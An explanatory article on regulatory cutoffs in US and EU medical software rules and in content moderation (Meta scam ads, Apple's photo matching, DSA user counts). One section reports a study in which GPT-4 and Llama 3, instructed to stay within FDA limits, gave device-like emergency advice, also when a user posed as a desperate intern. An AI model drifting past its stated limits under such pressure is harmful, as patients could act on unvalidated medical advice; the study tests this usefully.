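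The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept one output than to look for alternatives because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. In 2026 it still held that such software fails the recommendation test, but it announced enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce a rule that still applies. This discretion covers only software that passes the other three tests.

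For a developer, the FDA's enforcement discretion has the same effect as an exemption until the agency withdraws it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out this risk in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and they find it unclear why the FDA didn't reinterpret the test instead. The law firm Cooley says in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a singular recommendation can be non-device software, but under the guidance it is still a device, for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements.

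The FDA also didn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington notes. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Doctors often have more than one acceptable antibiotic to choose from, so the example suggests that the agency will apply the condition loosely, but software makers can't be sure that it will.

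The change on time-critical decisions matters much less. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA mostly moved this point from one test to another, and it had to reissue the guidance on January 29 to remove leftover references.

In 2022 the FDA listed software as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. The 2026 text lists software as a non-device if it uses the same kind of information to tell a clinician that the patient is within the approved population for a chemotherapy drug. The non-device software must follow the drug's official labelling, which is a safeguard, but otherwise the doctor sees much the same thing: a patient, a biopsy and the name of a drug.

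### One heart-risk calculator, several answers

The FDA's first example of enforcement discretion is a calculator that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. Suppose a doctor uses it at a yearly check-up and it shows a 14% risk.

The calculator passes the signal test because a clinic blood pressure reading and a finished laboratory result are single measurements. It passes the information test because doctors use all four inputs in ordinary care. It fails the recommendation test because it gives one specific output. To pass the review test, it should show the four inputs, describe the patients whose data produced the formula, report how well the formula predicted their outcomes, and flag a missing BNP result. The calculator needed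 FDA review in 2022, but the agency no longer requires it.

Small changes lead to different answers. The genetic and 24-hour rows in this table come directly from the FDA, and the rest follow from its other examples.

| Change to the calculator | Test it fails | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Recommendation | Device, not enforced |
| Gives a ranked list of prevention options instead of a score | None | Not a device |
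| Adds gene variants with no established relevance | Signal, information | Device, enforced |
| Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Review | Device, enforced |
| Reads blood pressure every hour from a monitor | Signal, information | Device, enforced |
| Reads the heart's electrical tracing | Signal, information | Device, enforced |
| Reads a cardiologist's written report on the tracing | Recommendation | Device, not enforced |
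| Hides the inputs and the data behind the score | Review | Device, enforced |
| Shows the score to the patient | Recommendation | Device, unless another FDA policy spares it |

FDA's 24-hour limit is not a fixed cutoff. In the agency's town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that one 24-hour prediction fails because the clinician has too little time to consider its basis, but that not all predictions of harm within 24 hours fail. The agency will leave alone software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A maker whose product predicts 30-day risk has to guess how the agency will treat it. A maker could also exploit the ambiguity by relabelling a 24-hour prediction as a 30-day one. A patient who is likely to have a heart attack tomorrow will also score high on a 30-day prediction, so the product could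 keep much of its urgent use under a different stated use.

The signal test seems to have an unstated cutoff somewhere between hourly and daily readings. The FDA treats five consecutive heartbeat intervals, hourly oxygen readings and a day's series of heart-damage tests as patterns. But its example of software that predicts hospital admission from daily heart rate and blood pressure readings fails only the recommendation and review tests, and software that interprets daily blood panels can pass all four tests. A maker could stay below the cutoff by giving the calculator one reading a day, but it would then miss overnight changes in blood pressure.

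### Ways to stay below the line

Most of these ways start with the statement of intended use. Under FDA regulations, intended use depends on what a maker's claims, advertising and product design objectively show. A maker's knowledge that doctors use a product in some other way does not by itself establish a new intended use. Software labelled "detects heart failure" is a device, but the same code labelled "organises information relevant to heart failure for a clinician's review" might not be. The maker can ask the FDA for a ruling but does not have to.

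Disclaimers are weakest when the product's design contradicts them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot, in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that it is still an unregulated device, because its actual intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care, without real safeguards against other uses. If the argument succeeds, explanations that clinicians can review don't help OpenAI, since software that advises patients fails the recommendation test whatever it discloses. The regulator has to decide how much of this use the company intended, which is legally difficult because a general chatbot will discuss symptoms with anyone who asks.

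A maker can avoid the device definition altogether by claiming that its product is for wellness. In 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was a device because blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing hypertension. Gonzalez and Newberger think this theory was weak. The FDA abandoned it in its revised wellness policy, issued on the same day as the decision-support guidance. A wristband may now show a blood pressure estimate if the maker intends it solely for wellness, it doesn't guide medical care, and the maker has validated any values that mimic clinical ones. The wristband may suggest that the user see a professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal. A user with a reading of 150/95 could therefore be advised to see a doctor without being told why.

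Companies can also let a different product handle the signal, for example by leaving the analysis of a scan to a cleared program and writing software that works from the resulting report. The FDA generally accepts the results of a legally marketed device as medical information when clinicians use that device as labelled. Dividing the work this way is often sensible engineering, since each part gets the check that suits it, but no reviewer has to examine how errors in the first program affect the second.

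Under the 2022 guidance, makers could also get a program with one good answer past the recommendation test by adding two worse ones. The 2026 change weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because offering a list can put software outside the device definition, while software that gives a single answer is still a device, against which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements.

### Language models and the review test

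Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions can keep a chatbot within the FDA's criteria for non-device software. They gave the criteria to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 and told the models to comply. They then asked for advice in preventive care and in emergencies, and judged whether each answer resembled a device's output.

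In preventive care, GPT-4 and Llama 3 both stayed within the criteria. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like. The models sometimes recommended treatment that only trained staff could give. When the user posed as a desperate intern, the models also gave device-like answers about preventive care.

The study used simulated cases and models that are now several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. It also assessed the form of the advice, not its accuracy. But it shows a problem that a better model won't necessarily remove. A conventional calculator has the same function whoever uses it, while a chatbot's function changes with each question, and a user can make it act as a medical device by typing "the patient has collapsed". Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health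 care providers are increasingly using such models for clinical decisions, although the makers do not intend this use.

Whether any language model can pass the review test depends on what "basis" means. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that the basis for a model's advice is a vast calculation of word probabilities, which no clinician can inspect. Any explanation the model generates afterwards is just more output and may not match the calculation. Its citations may be invented, or real but irrelevant to the claim, and the clinician would have to read every source to check.

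The FDA takes "basis" to mean something closer to the evidence. An official said at the town hall that software built on a language model may pass if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance also accepts a general description of machine-learning methods, together with the data and test results. So a model that quotes the relevant paragraph of a guideline and shows how the patient fits it could pass, however it found the paragraph. This seems more workable than requiring clinicians to understand the model's internal workings, because doctors routinely judge a colleague's advice by the evidence for it. But if checking the sources takes longer than making the decision unaided, few clinicians will check them.

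On August 18, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its framework rates a device on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but asks the agency to exclude software that is not legally a device. The two scales would therefore apply only to products that are already legally devices, and a product with dangerous outputs could still avoid them by passing the four tests. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

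### Did the 2022 line make software worse?

Developers argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance made software less useful and possibly less safe by requiring a program to offer several options even where guidelines point to one best treatment. It forced them to "engineer artificial choice into tools", according to critics cited in Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Developers also objected on legal grounds. The statutory test is whether software supports or provides recommendations, and the statute doesn't mention risk scores or urgent decisions. The FDA had added those conditions and dropped a more lenient policy for low-risk software that appeared in its 2019 draft, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes.

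The CDS Coalition, a developers' group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance. The agency refused in January 2025 and defended its position. A year later it relaxed some of the same points without asking for public comment, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026).

The FDA replies that a single answer discourages the independent review on which the exemption depends, but the developers have the better argument about lists. The FDA had little evidence for its claim, and Cooley observes that the agency still cites only one paper on automation bias, from an aeronautics institute in 2004. Even if the bias is strong, a list padded with extra options is a poor remedy, because a doctor who trusts the program will pick the first item.

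A doctor's review is a weaker check on risk scores than on drug recommendations. A doctor can compare a drug recommendation with a guideline, but can't check a 14% risk of a heart attack by looking at one patient, who will either have one or not. It takes thousands of cases to show whether a score is accurate. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a sepsis score that hundreds of American hospitals used without FDA review. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in a study published in 2021. The score missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right.

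Both versions of the guidance treat sepsis alerts as devices, so the 2026 change doesn't exempt that score, but it does exempt slower-acting scores with the same weakness. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was often too conservative about low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A better condition for enforcement discretion would be a published test on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied the data. The guidance recommends that makers describe their validation studies but sets no minimum.

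The case for regulation also depends on how well the regulator reviews devices, and the record is mixed. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For 24% of them, the makers had done no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients and then followed them, and 2% were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to face a recall. According to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, a later analysis found that only three of 1,357 listed AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. Most makers need to show only that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

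In terms of the V* formula, FDA review catches a smaller share of bad products than its reputation suggests, which weakens the argument for sending every risk score through it. The recall figure strengthens that argument because it suggests that clinical testing does separate better devices from worse ones, although makers of riskier devices may also differ in other ways.

### When a change needs a new submission

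A second cutoff applies whenever a maker changes a device that has passed review. For most devices, the maker needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes breaks this test into a series of questions. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the software to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. A change does need one if it creates a new risk of significant harm or could significantly affect how well the software performs its clinical task.

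The maker answers these questions itself. If it decides that no submission is necessary, it records its reasons in its own files, where FDA inspectors may read them later. As when a bank rates the materiality of its own model, the party that would bear the cost of review makes the first judgement.

Suppose the FDA clears a version of the heart-risk calculator that reads electrical tracings, and it catches 85% of the patients who later have a heart attack. Each of the maker's next five updates lowers that figure by one percentage point. If the maker compares each version with the one before, no single change looks significant. The 2017 guidance therefore tells makers to compare the changed software with the version the FDA most recently cleared. By the fifth update, that comparison shows a five-point drop, which the maker has to justify.

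This cutoff is expensive for software that learns from new data, because each retraining could require a submission. In December 2022 Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve future changes in advance. In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as "pre-authorised, bounded updates".

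A plan for the calculator might allow yearly retraining on data from new hospitals, with the same inputs and the same kind of patient. The maker would test each version on 5,000 patients whose data was not used in training, and release it only if it still predicted at least 85% of heart attacks without more false alarms. Adding a genetic test would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The law also requires that any later product claiming equivalence to the calculator be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not an updated one, which limits gradual drift from one product to the next.

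A plan works only if its limits are specific. A plan to "improve performance with new data" would allow almost any change, whereas an inspector can check each release against the 85% rule. Specific limits are easier to write for a calculator with one output than for a chatbot with millions of possible outputs.

No equivalent rule covers software that doesn't count as a device. If a company replaces a guideline search tool with a language model, the new version might fail the review test that the old one passed, but the FDA learns of the change only if the company, a user or a competitor reports it.

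### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU relies less on the clinician's review. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no exemption for software that explains its recommendations to a professional. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is class IIa or IIb, and all other device software is class I. A notified body (an independent organisation designated by a government) must assess products in class IIa and above before sale. The maker of an ordinary class I product certifies it without a notified body.

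The heart-risk calculator would need outside assessment in Europe because doctors would use its score to decide on treatment. A literal reading of the rule could even put it in class III, since a wrong decision about heart disease can kill. European guidance softens this by considering how much the software's output drives the decision, but software that only informs a decision about a mild condition is still in class IIa. The explanation to the doctor that helps the calculator avoid review in the United States would count in Europe only as part of a safe design.

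Rule 11 follows potential harm more closely than the American tests do, but it gives makers a different reason to adjust their claims, because describing a product as a tool for administration or general information can keep it out of class IIa or out of the regulation entirely. Makers must also estimate risks for a stated purpose, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that this approach conflicts with the models' general capabilities. Such products can still be certified. Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that uses a language model to search a curated set of guidelines and published literature, was certified in class IIb in 2025.

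Developers complain that Rule 11 leaves almost no medical software in class I. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the regulation that would rewrite the rule and let more low-risk software into the lower classes. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal, which does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

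## Content moderation: confidence scores, match counts and user numbers

Medical software makers have to measure their products against a definition that Congress wrote, but social media companies write their own cutoffs for human review, publish few of them and can change them overnight. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, does not set these cutoffs. It requires platforms to report their decisions, put qualified staff in charge of users' complaints, and take on heavier duties once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

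### One post's route

Someone writes "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends" under a friend's post about a television series. Before any person reads the comment, the platform runs it through a set of classifiers, one for each kind of violation. The threat classifier scores it 0.70. If the platform automatically removes comments that this classifier scores above 0.95 and sends those from 0.40 to 0.95 to human reviewers, the comment joins a queue. A moderator eventually opens it, sees that it is a joke between friends and leaves it up.

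At a score of 0.97, the software would have deleted the comment by itself. In the EU, the platform would then have to send the writer a statement of reasons and file a copy, without personal data, in a public database. The writer could complain to the platform and, if that failed, go to an independent settlement body or a court. At 0.20, nothing would happen unless another user reported the comment.

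To choose these cutoffs, a platform needs to know how often the classifier is right. Staff label a sample of posts by hand and compare their labels with the scores. In this invented sample of 10,000 posts, 500 are real threats:

| Remove automatically above | Posts removed | Real threats among them | Harmless posts removed | Threats not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 | 100 |
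| 0.80 | 350 | 315 (90%) | 35 | 185 |
| 0.90 | 220 | 209 (95%) | 11 | 291 |

Engineers call the percentage in the third column precision. Raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.90 keeps 89 harmless posts from being removed, but it leaves another 191 threats for human reviewers to find, or to go unnoticed if the queue is full. Precision is an average over all removed posts. With a cutoff of 0.60, four in ten of the posts just above it may be harmless, but posts with higher scores are harmless less often and raise the average. A company that wants 95% of its removals to be right can therefore use a much lower cutoff than one that removes only posts it is 95% sure about.

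### Meta asks for more confidence

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, would require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme and dropped some rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. Review of those posts is now mostly triggered by a report instead of a score, so an insult that nobody reports may never be checked, even if the classifier would have flagged it with high confidence.

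Meta had reason to think its cutoffs were too low. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That estimate corresponds to the first two rows of the table.

By the first report after the change, Meta's mistakes had halved, and the prevalence of violating content (its share of what users see) was largely unchanged in most areas. But EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals in some categories also fell by as much as half. If a platform goes from a million removals with 150,000 mistakes to half a million with 75,000, it makes half as many mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Later precision figures are better evidence of improved accuracy. The Post Millennial's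 *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, which quotes a Meta press release, puts precision on Facebook above 90% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 80 to 90% before the change.

The same press release put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which sounds far better than one wrongful removal in every ten. The two figures are compatible because Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted.

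Neither figure includes the violations that a higher cutoff leaves up. Prevalence should include them, but Meta measures it against its own rules, which it narrowed the same month it raised its cutoffs. A post about immigrants that broke the rules in December but not in February stopped counting toward prevalence while it was still on the site.

### Removals and reversals in Europe

The DSA was supposed to give outsiders better numbers than these. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms also publish summary reports, which have had to follow a common template since July 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* presents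 the categories shared by the statements and the reports as a way to check one against the other.

Trujillo and colleagues did that check and found problems at all eight platforms. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay between making a decision and filing the statement was 30.9 days. TikTok's was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat reported almost immediately. Before the new template, other researchers had found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in their summary reports, but not in the database. Outsiders still can't say with confidence what share of removals a person looked at.

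Users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% rate can't be assumed to hold for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Many who have a case never appeal, so the reversals are a rough minimum for the number of decisions that platforms were not prepared to defend.

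Users who are still unhappy can go to a settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of those they closed. Some users win by default. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe complains of many cases in which the platform never hands over the disputed content and the Centre finds for the user on procedure alone. A default decision doesn't show that the platform misjudged the post, and the platform doesn't have to obey it, because the DSA gives these bodies no power to bind either side.

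### No complaint by machine alone

The DSA allows software to make the first decision alone, but Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and to make those decisions "not solely on the basis of automated means". A complaint triggers this requirement regardless of the confidence score or how few people saw the post. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt.

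It is less clear what the staff must do. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that "supervision" could mean overseeing the system without examining each complaint. On that reading, a platform could let a second program rule on 100,000 complaints a day while an employee checks a few hundred of its decisions. Most users would get only a second automated decision, which is hard to reconcile with the words "not solely".

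The Commission's figures suggest that the stricter reading would require a more modest investment of labour than the potentially enormous one Verfassungsblog points to. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million complaints would have occupied about 780 full-time reviewers across all platforms for two years. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 3,900. Facebook alone had some 15,000 reviewers in 2023. The workload would be uneven across languages, and a one-minute look may not be worth much, but the labour required is a weak argument for the looser reading.

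### The 95% rule for fraudulent advertisers

The most detailed public account of a platform's cutoff concerns advertisements and comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reporters read in 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints their stories. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

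Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Advertisers on Facebook bid against each other for space, and Meta makes likely fraudsters below the cutoff bid more to win. Staff called these "penalty bids". Systems with two cutoffs ordinarily send the doubtful cases between them to a person, but Meta usually charges these advertisers more instead.

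If the estimates are accurate, one in five advertisers rated 80% likely to be scammers is honest and still pays the higher price. The other four can keep running their scams as long as they earn enough to cover it.

If the only choices are to ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% cutoff makes sense when banning an honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. That may be roughly true for Meta, which sets the cutoff and earns money from every advertiser below it. When Meta bans an honest advertiser, it loses that revenue, but when it keeps a fraudulent one, the victims bear most of the loss. Someone who also counted the victims' losses would choose a lower cutoff.

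According to the documents, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, an amount the documents describe as more than the likely cost of "any regulatory settlement".

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would lose more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. The $135 million is about 4% of the $3.5 billion that "higher risk" scam ads brought in over a typical half-year. The team could probably block more than that, because Meta can sell a rejected ad's space to the next bidder, and only the difference in price counts as a loss.

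A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large customers, called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets give this some support. It planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% within 2025, which would have been difficult under a strict 0.15% cap unless other ads replaced nearly all the lost income. Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that tests of penalty bids showed fewer scam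 reports and slightly lower revenue. The penalty therefore seems to do some good and isn't simply a way to make money, but that doesn't explain why a ban should wait for 95% certainty.

#### When human review protects the advertiser

In China, Meta sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies. Meta often shuts down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as its software flags it, but a flagged ad bought through one of these agencies stays up until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". In May 2025, staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month and found that more than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection.

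A requirement for human review can work for or against enforcement, depending on what happens while the case waits. Banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024, while a special team worked on them. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, so Meta verified its advertisers' identities before the deadline. Taiwan's government reports that scam ads for investments fell by 96%, but it also built its own scanning system and a public reporting portal. In its own tests, Meta attributed a drop of up to 29% to verification alone in the markets that required it. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue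 by showing the blocked ads more often in other countries.

Japan relied on a softer check, in which regulators searched Meta's public ad library to see how many scams turned up. Meta's staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. Because staff were removing scams from the searches that regulators made, the results stopped being a fair sample of all Meta's ads. Stone correctly replied that an ad removed from the library also disappears from the platform.

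### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021, Apple proposed a system to find known child sexual abuse images in photos uploaded to iCloud. The number of such images in an account would trigger human review. According to Apple (2021), the phone would compute a fingerprint for each photo with NeuralHash, an algorithm built to recognise the same picture after resizing or cropping. It would then compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images and upload the sealed result with the photo.

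Apple's servers could not open any of the results, or count the matches, until an account had about 30 matches. They could then open only the matching results, each of which held a low-resolution copy of the picture. Apple would check the copies with a second, independent fingerprint, and then a person would review them. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed child sexual abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to a child safety organisation.

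The count was there because even a very accurate matcher makes mistakes when it checks billions of photos. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. To be careful, it assumed a rate of one in a million. On that assumption, the chance of a false alarm for an innocent user with 20,000 photos works out as follows:

| Matches needed | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms among 100 million such users |
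|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 2 million |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 760,000 | 130 |
| 6 | 1 in 11 trillion | None expected |

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be less than one in a trillion. A threshold of six matches would have met that target for this user, but Apple chose 30 to cover a library larger than any that existed. An innocent user with 5 million photos would expect five false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would still be only about one in 35 trillion.

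The reasoning is sound but has two weaknesses. Apple described its assumed error rate of one in a million as two orders of magnitude worse than the measured rate of three in 100 million, but it is only about 33 times worse. Apple also found no false matches in a test of 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, the kind of innocent photo most likely to be falsely matched, but that result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 167,000. Even at that rate, requiring 30 matches would protect any library of up to about 900,000 photos.

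The calculation's other weakness is that it treats each photo as an independent draw. People take bursts of nearly identical shots, and if one of them matches by accident, the rest probably will too, so thirty frames of one scene could count as 30 matches. Apple's second fingerprint and its human reviewers would very likely have caught such a case, which means that avoiding false flags depended more on the reviewers than the one-in-a-trillion figure suggests.

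Customers, privacy advocates and some Apple employees objected, as ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned that attackers can make pictures that trigger false alarms in image detectors. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different images with the same NeuralHash fingerprint. Apple relied on the second fingerprint to guard against such false matches.

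The most damaging objection was that once phones could check photos against a list, a government might demand that the list include political images, a concern that had little to do with error rates. Apple answered that it would accept only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations under at least two different governments, that reviewers would confirm only abuse images, and that it would refuse any such demand. Outsiders could audit the first of these, a technical safeguard, but the last was a promise. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

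### Forty-five million users

The DSA's size cutoff, 45 million average monthly users in the EU, is about a tenth of the EU's population. A service at or above it must assess and reduce the risks its whole system poses to minors, elections, public security and other areas, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors examine the platform's methods, and the cutoff does not require a person to review any individual post.

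The latest services to cross the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users are Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which the European Commission classed as a search engine. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, August 31, 2026) gives them four months to comply. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the companies declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. Roblox is less than 4% over the threshold, so the method of counting users could easily have decided its status.

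That method is loose. A user is anyone who posts on a platform or sees what others have posted there. Platforms should exclude bots and count a person who uses both the app and the website only once, but the law doesn't require them to track individuals. The Commission can set a method in binding rules but never has. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube declared 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even adding every business and foreign tourist brings the possible total to only about 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, complained about the lack of precise guidance and said that privacy limits make it hard to recognise one person on several devices, although its figures were for signed-in users. YouTube is far above the cutoff in any case, but an error of that size would determine whether a platform near the cutoff is counted as above it.

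In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando, a German online fashion shop, in its dispute over the count. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other merchants sell on its site, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando put the users of that part at about 30 million, based on the merchants' share of sales, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. The court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other merchants' offers, partly because those offers appeared on the same product page as its own. The Commission could therefore treat all the visitors as having seen them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025).

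The ruling makes the company bear the consequences of poor records, which is sensible, since only the company could have kept better ones. It also ignores the share of sales, because the DSA counts people who see an offer, whether or not they buy. Zalando's chief executive complained that the Commission had counted its "visitors" but other companies' "users", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Zalando appealed in November 2025 (case C-724/25 P, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*), and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

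Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, has so far stayed below the threshold. It declared 41 million EU users in February 2024, so 10% growth would have put it above the threshold. That summer the European Commission's research centre began its own technical estimate of the number, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*. Telegram told the broadcaster DW that it did not meet the threshold. The Commission later told the European Parliament that it was monitoring platforms with growing user numbers, and that Belgium's regulator was responsible for Telegram in the meantime.

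Telegram no longer gives a user number. Its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* states only that the parts of its service that may count as an online platform had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users as of February 2026. The DSA obliges platforms to publish their user numbers every six months, and it is doubtful that an upper limit satisfies that duty. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, point out that anyone can read a public channel without subscribing, so a count of subscribers or account holders would miss many readers. They also compare Telegram with WhatsApp's similar Channels feature, which recorded more than 194,000 moderation decisions over the same 180 days in which Telegram recorded about 12,000.

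WhatsApp's private messages don't count towards the cutoff either, but the Commission designated it in January 2026 because Channels alone had reached 45 million users (European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026)). Telegram does not appear to have been through the same process by early December 2026. Zalando kept poor records and was given the highest possible count, while Telegram publishes no figure and still appears to be treated as below the cutoff. This difference doesn't prove that Telegram's count is false.

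### Users who stay just inside the rules

Users also adjust to cutoffs. In 2016 Stevie Chancellor and colleagues published a study of about 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some hashtags, users replaced them with altered spellings that became more elaborate over time. Participation and support rose 15 to 30% in communities that used the altered tags. The restrictions may still have kept newcomers from finding the material, which the study could not measure.

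Classifiers, like lists of banned words, have been vulnerable to small changes in the text. In 2018, Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues reproduced seven hate speech detectors and found all of them brittle when a program made such changes. Today's language models read distorted spelling much better than those detectors did, so the result is a poor guide to how often this kind of evasion works now.

Other users don't disguise anything and stop just short of a violation. In November 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to what the rules forbid, wherever Facebook draws the line. Facebook published a sketch of this pattern but not the data behind it. If the pattern holds, moving the line only changes where these users cluster. Facebook responded by showing posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line, to reduce the reward for approaching it.

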